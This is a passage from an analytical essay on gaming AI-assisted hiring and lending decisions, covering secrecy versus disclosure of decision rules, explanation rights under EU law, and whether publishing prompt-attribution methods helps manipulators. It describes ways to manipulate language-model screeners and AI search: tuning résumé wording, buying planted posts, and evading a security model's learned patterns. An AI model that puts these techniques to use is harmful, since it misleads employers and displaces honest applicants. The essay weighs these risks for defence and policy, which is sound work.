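| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
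| Change nothing | −1 |
| Add one phrase at random | −1.3 |
| Add all ten | −4 |
| Add the right phrase, having learned which it is | 0.5 |

As long as the ranking stays secret, the applicant does best to change nothing. Publishing it makes the edit worthwhile.

Secrecy works here only because each phrase has a fairly high cost. If each cost 0.1, adding all ten would give a payoff of 0, which is better than −1, so the applicant wouldn't need the ranking. In this example, secrecy deters only edits that cost between 0.2 and 2 each. Rewording takes very little effort with a language model, so many edits probably cost less than 0.2.

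Publishing the rule can also lead people to improve. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Suppose the student has ten hours to spend, and each hour of studying adds two points to both scores, each hour of cheating adds three points to the test, and each hour of copying adds three points to the homework.

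| How the student spends ten hours | Grade if only the test counts | Grade if both count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating on the test | 30 | 15 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 15 |

If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade fastest. If the test and homework count equally, studying does, and the teacher can announce the weights openly. To match one hour of studying, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If studying added only one point per hour to each score, matching it would take 40 minutes in total, and no weighting would make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever some rule that rewards better results can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

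An employer could apply this by announcing that Docker experience counts and then testing shortlisted applicants on Docker. Inventing experience would still help an applicant's résumé, but only learning Docker would also help on the test.

### When disclosure leads to worse decisions

According to NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, governments and companies often argue that they need secrecy to prevent gaming in areas such as tax audits, counter-terrorism, credit and life insurance. The argument is strongest when a system relies on an indirect measure that people can easily fake. If a tax authority published the exact pattern of deductions that triggers an audit, it would help people cheat while avoiding that pattern. Hardt and colleagues hope to design rules that work even when everyone knows them, but accept that accuracy may sometimes require secrecy.

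Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that people can game a decision in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. It depends on how closely the measured feature is tied to what should decide the outcome, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a mistaken decision. Here is how those tests might apply to hiring:

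| Feature that raises the score | Tied to ability? | Easy to alter? | Would altering it cause a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a supervised coding test | Closely | No | Not if the applicant has learned to code |
| Mentioning Docker | Fairly closely | Yes | If the claim is false |
| Writing "developed" instead of "built" | Hardly | Yes | If it puts a weaker applicant ahead |

The range may be wider for language models than for the systems Cofone and Strandburg had in mind in 2019. A credit score uses a limited set of measurements, many of which take time or money to change. A language model can respond to any word in a résumé, and an applicant can change any of them. But if the choice of a verb decides who gets an interview, hiding that fact leaves the employer with a bad system. Averaging the model's answers over several versions of the prompt might fix it.

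False claims are easier to deter. In the ten-phrase example, adding the right phrase gains the applicant 2 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 1.5. Suppose the employer checks one in four of the people it accepts, and anyone caught lying loses the place, worth 2, and suffers a further penalty of 5. The expected loss from lying is then 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, which exceeds the gain of 1.5, so lying is not worthwhile even if everyone knows which phrase works. Applicants whose claims are true lose nothing from the check. The full title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) names this risk of an audit as the missing lever.

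Designing a rule that withstands gaming without secrecy can be difficult. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some cost functions, such as those based on the price of extra books. For general cost functions, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally optimal, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. These are worst-case results, so a particular hiring system may be easier to protect. But the employer would also need to know how hard each edit is for an applicant to make, and nobody seems to have measured this for résumé wording.

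### What happens when people guess the rule

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest score is at least 60. Applicants can inflate their scores by up to ten points before the loan stops being worth the trouble, so the lender sets the bar at 70. If it publishes the bar, everyone from 60 to 69 inflates their score to 70 and gets a loan. Someone at 59 can reach only 69 and is turned down. The lender makes no mistakes, but many qualified people have to go to some trouble to get a loan.

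If the lender keeps the bar secret and applicants believe it is 67, those between 60 and 66 inflate their scores to 67, and those between 67 and 69 do nothing. The lender rejects them all, although all are qualified. If applicants instead believe the bar is 72, only those at 60 and 61 lose out, because they think they can't get a loan. In this example, a small underestimate does much more damage than a small overestimate.

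Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error(f, f̂) − error(f, f)

Here f is the real rule and f̂ is what applicants think it is. The first term is the lender's error rate when people respond to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they know the rule. The difference can be negative, because a wrong guess sometimes leads unqualified people to make useless changes. Ghalme and colleagues prove that it is positive if the share of the population who would be accepted under an open rule but not under a secret one is more than twice the lender's error rate under the open rule.

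They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. Each applicant inferred the lender's rule from a sample of other people's details and outcomes, then changed features such as the use of a bank card. With small samples, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points. Even with 4,096 examples, more than any real applicant is likely to see, the increase was about four points.

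Much of this loss fell on qualified people. With the smallest samples, the lender rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under an open rule. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's real social network to examine what individuals might infer from their contacts. One woman would have got a loan with her original details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion from this, changed her details and was refused too.

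The comparison somewhat favours openness, because the lender in the simulation had already raised its bar, expecting everyone to know the rule. A lender whose applicants knew nothing would have less reason to raise it. The simulation also used Prosper's own risk ratings as the correct answers, rather than whether people repaid. The simulation still gives decision-makers a reason to care about how secrecy affects applicants, since hiding the rule also makes it harder to predict how people will respond.

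Disclosing a decision rule doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who have only partial knowledge of a system because it is too complex, its owner keeps it private, or they misjudge it. A published attribution could itself mislead people, because a positive score for a phrase doesn't mean that repeating the phrase would help.

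### Who learns the rule anyway

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. Ghalme and colleagues describe a German campaign in which people donated their data to help reconstruct the secret credit score used by the company SCHUFA. A recruitment coach could do something similar by comparing many clients' results, and a former employee might remember the template.

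Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy can create inequality between insiders and outsiders. In an invented example, ten equally good applicants compete for five interviews, so each has a 50% chance. If two of them learn from a coach how to secure an interview, the other eight have only a 37.5% chance of getting one of the remaining three. If the employer publishes the same advice and all ten follow it, everyone's chance returns to 50%. Baxi and colleagues similarly found that self-promotional text helped less as more applicants used it.

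Publishing the rule helps outsiders less when following it takes money or time, such as paying for a course rather than adding a sentence. The employer may also respond to the edits. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy. For example, if every applicant began to mention Docker, an employer might give it less weight, which would hurt those who had used it.

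### Sharing only part of the explanation

An employer could choose something between full secrecy and publishing every score. How much this protects the system from gaming depends on who can query it, because someone who can submit many versions of an application and see the results can work out what drives the decision without the employer disclosing it.

A coarse explanation might be that the résumé lacked evidence of automated testing, with no score for each word. An honest applicant could then add the evidence or contest the result, but would learn little about which verb to use. An applicant who could submit résumés to the system and see the results could still test different wordings of that evidence. Naming part of the document would make this search easier. If a 400-word résumé had ten equal sections, an applicant who knew which section mattered could test deleting each of its 40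 words instead of all 400.

Query limits affect individuals more than organisations. If each person could run 20 tests, an applicant could score the complete résumé and then score it again with each of 19 phrases removed in turn. A coaching company with 200 clients could run 4,000 tests. Even with a limit of one application per person, people can compare results, as the applicants in the Prosper simulation did, although small effects are harder to measure. People can also test a public model instead, but the results may not transfer to the real system.

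Adding random noise to the score also hides small effects better than large ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of five points, a tester needs about four runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point effect, but about 100 to detect a two-point effect. If the system always adds the same noise to the same text, the tester could get new noise by making harmless changes between runs. With this much noise, an honest applicant whose true score is two points above the threshold would be rejected about 34% of the time. An employer could avoid this by adding noise only to the explanation, but then anyone who can query the system could ignore the explanation and measure the scores directly.

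Another option is to publish the attributions after the hiring round has closed. Journalists and researchers could then examine past decisions, and applicants could not use the results in that round. Their usefulness in the next round would depend on what had changed. Shopping agents' preferences for positions on a page shifted when Google updated a model, but a requirement for three years' experience could easily remain through several model changes. Anyone with access to the current system could test which old results still held. Delay also hurts rejected applicants, who may need the explanation while they can still challenge the decision.

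#### Access for auditors only

An employer could show the full attributions to an auditor and only a summary to applicants. The auditor's access wouldn't give applicants new information, although applicants who can query the model could still run their own tests. This is particularly useful against slanted templates because the auditor can also inspect the employer's instructions.

EU law already provides for access of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to give access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint independent auditors. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the authorities that supervise the market. In a presentation on the proposed amendment, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the European Commission explained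 that the market authorities could enforce such requests under this provision, but the rights bodies could not. It also pointed to the AI Act's strong confidentiality rules.

An auditor might also hide the attribution method from the company it is auditing, but the company may still be able to influence the result. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this for data attribution, which some researchers and companies want to use to pay authors according to how much their work in the training data influenced what a model writes. The paper tested whether an AI company could reduce these payments without seeing or querying the attribution method.

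Researchers trained a small model on 20 out-of-copyright books, treating 15 as if their authors were entitled to payment and the other five as free. They then trained the model further on the 15 books and made it partly unlearn the five free ones. The attribution methods tend to give more credit to examples that a model has learned less well, so credit moved to the free books. The share of each dollar going to the 15 books' authors fell from $0.72 to $0.26 under one method and to $0.60 under another.

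This would have reduced the quality of the company's model. Its accuracy at predicting the next token in the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%, although another language model matched its output to the right book more often than before. A milder version of this approach reduced the authors' share to $0.47 under the first method and left accuracy at 58%.

This differs from prompt attribution in method and purpose, and the model was tiny. But the attack relied only on a general weakness of such methods, and prompt attribution has weaknesses too. For example, a software supplier that padded a slanted instruction with harmless detail wouldn't need to know exactly how the auditor calculated the scores.

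### Duties to explain

Some decision-makers can't choose complete secrecy. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment tools. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

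It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Before the 2026 amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry said in a consumer guide that the right would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment didn't change the AI Act's general start date. The amendment also didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, it appears to leave unchanged the dates of obligations that it doesn't specifically address. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify recruitment tools as high-risk now don't apply until 2 December 2027.

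Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system was introduced before the classification rules apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer that introduces a screening system before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them also has a grace period. Without that notice, applicants may not know to ask for an explanation.

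The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, but doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which also provides a right to an explanation, applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. It may matter most when a human makes the final decision using an AI's output, because such decisions can fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated ones.

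Neither law clearly requires an employer to publish a score for every word. An employer could explain that software compared the résumé with the job's requirements and found no evidence of automated testing, and that a recruiter relied on this result. The applicant could then correct or contest that finding. A full list of word scores would reveal more about the system's behaviour, but it would be a poor explanation of why the applicant didn't get an interview.

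## Does publishing attribution methods do more harm than good?

An employer can keep its attribution results from applicants, but a researcher who publishes a general method gives it to everyone at once and can't take it back. Would manipulation have succeeded more often or less often if the researcher had kept the method private?

The answer may depend on what the researcher releases:

- a method, such as a formula for scoring each part of a prompt;
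- code that runs the method, from a research script to a website where anyone can paste in text;
- results that name a weak point, such as which column of a web page a particular shopping agent favours.

Attribution methods work on many models, but using them takes skill. Once a specific weak point is published, exploiting it takes almost no skill, though it applies to only one system and may disappear when the model changes.

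In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much publishing helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For both groups, they ask whether people would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

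### Would manipulators find it anyway?

Leave-one-out means deleting a phrase and running the prompt again. Anyone who can query a model could think of that, so publishing the idea adds almost nothing. Few applicants would invent a sampling scheme for Shapley values, but they may not need one, since authors can use trial and error alone to raise the scores that AI reviewers give their papers.

Manipulators can also pay someone else to do the work. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a vendor $14 to promote a research topic they had made up. The vendor produced 13 public posts, mostly on sites that AI search services already cited often, and one such service cited a post within an hour. A single purchase can't show how often this works, but it shows that a manipulator can buy a result without understanding any method.

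Keeping explanations private doesn't always stop people from using them. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations to extract private data or copy a model, attackers can work out explanations themselves after a service stops providing them.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against one version of this argument. Researchers often call a paper harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds little to the existing literature. Every group could reason like that, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. If the field had published nothing on attribution, manipulators could still use deletion and trial and error, but they would lack free libraries such as Captum. Asking about the whole field is a fair test for a policy on future work. However, the existing libraries limit the extra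 harm from one more paper today, because nobody can withdraw them.

### Who could put it to use?

People gain most from a publication when they can apply the knowledge in it but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For attribution, it probably includes résumé coaches and marketing firms that employ a programmer. Publishing code extends the zone to people with less skill, and a demonstration website extends it to almost anyone.

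Withholding code probably protects less against misuse than it did in 2020, because a manipulator could use a language model to turn a published formula into a working tool. Blandfort and colleagues used language models extensively for the programming in their audit of moral choices.

Even with the code, an outsider lacks the employer's template and often doesn't know which model it uses. General prompting tips are a poor substitute because a tip that helps with one model can hurt with another. In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 papers on prompting and tested some of the advice, including adding "Please" to a question. On a test of common sense, this raised a Llama 3.1 model's score from 76% to 83.5% but lowered a Qwen 2.5 model's from 55% to 45.5%. A published weak point of the employer's actual system would not have this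 problem, because it would already apply to the model and template in use.

### What would defenders gain?

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies could often make the same discoveries themselves. Publication should therefore help small employers, journalists, regulators and rejected applicants more than it helps those companies. But many employers did not realise how heavily their staff relied on AI when shortlisting, so they are unlikely to read papers on Shapley values and would benefit mainly if their software supplier did.

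The same finding can help people detect bias or hide it. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When the prompt emphasised contradictions, a small Qwen3 model caught 97.0% of them, up from 80.7%. It also answered "contradiction" eight percentage points more often, yet its overall accuracy barely changed (85.8% before, 86.4% after). An employer could learn from this to check which answer a template's errors favour as well as how many there are, but a dishonest software supplier could learn that a template can favour one answer and still pass an accuracy test.

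Researchers can also cause harm unintentionally, through what Mohammadi calls prompt hacking. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also covers such careless use. Publication has a clearer benefit in these cases, because the person who would cause the harm could read the paper and avoid causing it.

### Can anyone fix the weakness?

Much of the thinking about risky AI papers comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the program's maker first, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was concerned that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

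Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing flaws tends to work for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for owners to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

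Like the locks, token noise has to be dealt with one system at a time. A screening model has to respond to wording, so employers or their suppliers can adopt only partial remedies, such as averaging over several prompts. Unlike a software update that closes a hole, a new version of a model may only move the weakness. In one shopping agent, for example, the row of products it chose most often changed from one version to the next.

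Publishing a detector can help manipulators too. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so they could learn to detect it. When the researchers filtered out the articles their detector recognised, they had more trouble detecting the rest, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A manipulator with a copy of a detector can do the same filtering before submitting anything.

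The analogy with software still holds for particular faults. If a template contains a slanted sentence or a pass/fail question that everyone passes, the employer can rewrite it the same day. A researcher who finds such a fault in a named product can therefore warn the operator before publishing. Liu, Hong and colleagues told the affected parties about the weaknesses they had found in AI search. A researcher publishing a general method has no specific operator to warn and no repair to wait for.

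Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. They were thinking largely of faked voices and text, which exploit habits that society can't easily change. Misuse of attribution also has no simple fix, but attribution seems to add less to what a manipulator can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider only the effects on misuse, and the benefits of open research for science and public accountability could outweigh a modest increase in manipulation.

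### The debate over interpretability research

Researchers who study the inner workings of models had a similar argument in 2023, in an online discussion titled *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. They were worried about a different risk, that a better understanding of models would help companies build more powerful AI faster than it helped anyone make AI safe, but several of the arguments also apply to publishing attribution methods.

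Auditors have more to gain from better attribution methods than manipulators do. Unreliable rankings hurt manipulators less because they can test each edit. So attribution only partly fits one participant's view that a tool too weak to help build stronger models would also be too weak to help with safety, and that a good tool would help with both.

Supporters of publication replied that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small repairs. Attribution has already benefited from such scrutiny. Huang and Chan could expose the flaw in a standard test of faithfulness because other researchers had published the test and the methods it ranked.

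Others preferred to share work within a small trusted group. That would suit a method that only a few specialists needed, but it works poorly for auditing because rejected applicants and journalists would be outside the group. Another participant would withhold work only when there was a specific reason to expect harm, and compared withholding it over a vague worry to suppressing ordinary physics because someone might someday build a bomb. By that standard, a researcher would publish a new way to estimate Shapley values but hesitate to publish a list of phrases that raise applicants' scores in one recruiter's system.

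*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the same field, still lists malicious exploitation among the risks.

### What researchers say about their own papers

Blandfort and colleagues accept that their measurements could show a malicious user which kinds of appeal steer a model towards harmful or biased choices. To limit this risk, they tested familiar kinds of influence instead of optimised attacks, and they say they reported aggregated results "rather than per-model recipes". They also worry that readers will mistake forced choices in an experiment for evidence of a model's values.

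Blandfort and colleagues don't follow this policy strictly. Their paper includes a case study of GPT-5.2 with results for each condition. They also released their test software and data, so anyone can produce the missing details for a model of their choice. Releasing these makes sense if the aim is for such audits to become routine, as they hope. But it means the aggregated figures protect only against people who read the paper and don't run the code.

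Do and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could help people write prompts for misinformation, hate speech or privacy violations. They say they don't expect it to be "inherently more advantageous for harmful purposes than for positive applications", and they planned to release their code and data. They may well be right, but even a tool that helps honest and dishonest users equally could do more harm than good, depending on how many of each there are and how much damage the dishonest ones do.

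Kim and colleagues name hiring, finance, healthcare, education and legal decisions as areas where a prompt could steer a model towards biased judgments or selective evidence. They ask people to use their framework to audit prompts, and not to make answers more persuasive without scrutiny. They also provide a notebook with their prompts and code. Other researchers need it to check the results, but anyone who downloads it can ignore the request about how to use the framework.

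Liu and colleagues give the most reassuring answers in their paper on the gradient method Jacobian Scopes. The NeurIPS conference requires a checklist, and one item asks what safeguards accompany data or models with a high risk of misuse. Liu and colleagues answered "N/A" and wrote that their work posed no such risks. The question is narrow, and its examples include language models and scraped datasets, so their answer is weak evidence about whether the method could be misused.

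In response to a separate item about harm to society in general, Liu and colleagues call the risk "relatively indirect", because their method describes a model's behaviour and gives no extra control over it. The method changes nothing by itself, but a person can use such a description to choose an edit, as Feng and colleagues did to change the tone of a text. Liu and colleagues also host a public demonstration, which takes less skill to use than other forms of release.

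Other papers on explanation methods have also answered "N/A" to the question about safeguards. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) gave that answer because it released only an implementation of its method, with no new language model or scraped dataset. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gave it because the researchers knew of no particular risk of misuse. Because the reasons differ, the number of such answers would be a poor guide to how risky the field is.

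The risk is more concrete when a paper identifies what a security tool overlooks. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examines how a language model finds security flaws in code. The researchers warn that attackers could write flawed code that avoids the patterns the model has learned to look for. They still judge that the benefits of openness outweigh this risk, and they recommend testing such tools against the published weaknesses and monitoring for evasion attempts. These precautions work only if the people running the tools hear about the paper.

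None of these statements cites a measurement of misuse. They are informed guesses by people who have a professional interest in publishing but also know the methods best.

### How much would defences have to prevent?

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to manipulate one kind of AI-assisted decision, and 300 (30%) succeed. Publishing a method raises the success rate to 36%, but also leads to new defences. The last column shows what share of successes those defences must prevent to bring the total back to 300.

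| | Attempts | Success rate before new defences | Successes before new defences | Share to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not published | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | – |
| Published | 1,000 | 36% | 360 | 17% |
| Published, half as many attempts again | 1,500 | 36% | 540 | 44% |
| Published, half as many attempts again, method no better than trial and error | 1,500 | 30% | 450 | 33% |

With the same number of attempts, the defences must prevent 60 of 360 successes, or one sixth. If attempts also rise by half, they must prevent 240 of 540. In general, the break-even share is

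d = 1 − 1 / (a × u)

where a is the number of attempts after publication divided by the number before, and u is the same ratio for the success rate. Here u is 1.2, and a is either 1 or 1.5.

In the last row, the method is useless to manipulators, but publishing it still does harm that the benefits must outweigh. The publicity encourages more people to try, and some of them succeed by trial and error. With these numbers, a 50% rise in attempts matters more than the improvement in technique. A researcher who considers only how well a method works could miss the effect of publicity, such as a press release titled "How to beat the hiring algorithm".

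The defences also have to reach the systems that people attack. Suppose a defence stops half of all manipulation where an employer uses it. It would prevent one sixth of successes overall if it covered a third of attempts, and 44% if it covered 89%. This makes Shevlane and Dafoe's point about spreading a solution important. A single supplier could protect thousands of employers with one change, but persuading thousands of employers to change their own templates could take years.

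If defences take time to appear, they must prevent an even larger share of successes afterwards. Without publication, there would be 900 successes over three years. Suppose the researcher publishes, attempts stay at 1,000 a year, and defences take a year to appear. There would be 360 successes in the first year, so to keep the three-year total to 900, defences must prevent 180 of the 720 successes otherwise expected over the next two years, or 25%. If defences take two years, they must prevent half of the successes in the third. This is a reason to give software suppliers an early copy, even when they can't prepare a complete fix.

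The break-even share includes only defences that exist because of the publication, so an employer that would have averaged over several prompts anyway does not count. The model also counts every manipulation as equally harmful, and it leaves out the honest applicants whom a defence wrongly flags and the unfair rejections that an auditor helps to overturn.

### The case on each side

The best argument for publishing is that secrecy would hurt the people affected by a decision more than the prompt authors whose work they need to check. Prompt authors can already test wordings on their own systems. The people affected have little access and no research budget, so they depend far more on published methods to show that a template is slanted. Outsiders who want to manipulate a system can do so by trial and error, and in most published experiments attribution gives them a small advantage.

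The case for withholding attribution methods starts with the lack of a patch for the weaknesses they reveal. A manipulator needs only one edit that works, while defenders have to protect many separate systems against all such edits, at a cost. Many defenders will never hear about the research. Better tools could also make attribution more useful to manipulators, and by then researchers could not withdraw the papers those tools were built on. The people harmed, such as an applicant who loses a place to someone with a tuned résumé, usually don't find out and have no say in the decision to publish.

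On present evidence, the case for publishing seems stronger for general methods, mainly because manipulators appear to gain little from them. The case for withholding is stronger for a ranking of phrases from a named system that is still in use, where the operator could fix at least part of the problem if warned. Ready-made tools fall in between. A website that runs attribution on a small open model is useful for teaching, and an applicant would learn little from it about any employer's system. A website that suggested edits for a popular screening product would be much harder to defend.

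### Measurements that would settle it

The break-even formula needs three numbers, and nobody has measured any of them for attribution in real decisions. The easiest to measure is u, the ratio of success rates. Researchers could estimate it by comparing edits guided by attribution with unguided edits under the same query limit. By the standard statistical formula, they would need about 960 attempts of each kind to reliably distinguish a success rate of 36% from one of 30%. Smaller experiments could easily miss or exaggerate a difference of this size.

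The change in attempts, a, is harder to measure because edited text looks like any other text. A hiring platform could compare how many people submit several nearly identical résumés before and after a well-known method comes out, but this would miss anyone who tested their edits on a substitute model. Anonymous surveys of applicants and résumé coaches could cover some of those cases. They could also include a question about where people learned the technique, to help rule out attempts that didn't result from the published research.

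To measure the effect on defences, researchers could send a new method, before publishing it, to a randomly chosen half of the software suppliers willing to take part. After a few months, they could try the same set of manipulative edits on every supplier's system. The difference between the two halves would show how much manipulation suppliers prevent because they know about the method. The experiment would also show how many suppliers act at all on a paper sent to them directly. Probably no more would act on a paper they had to find themselves.
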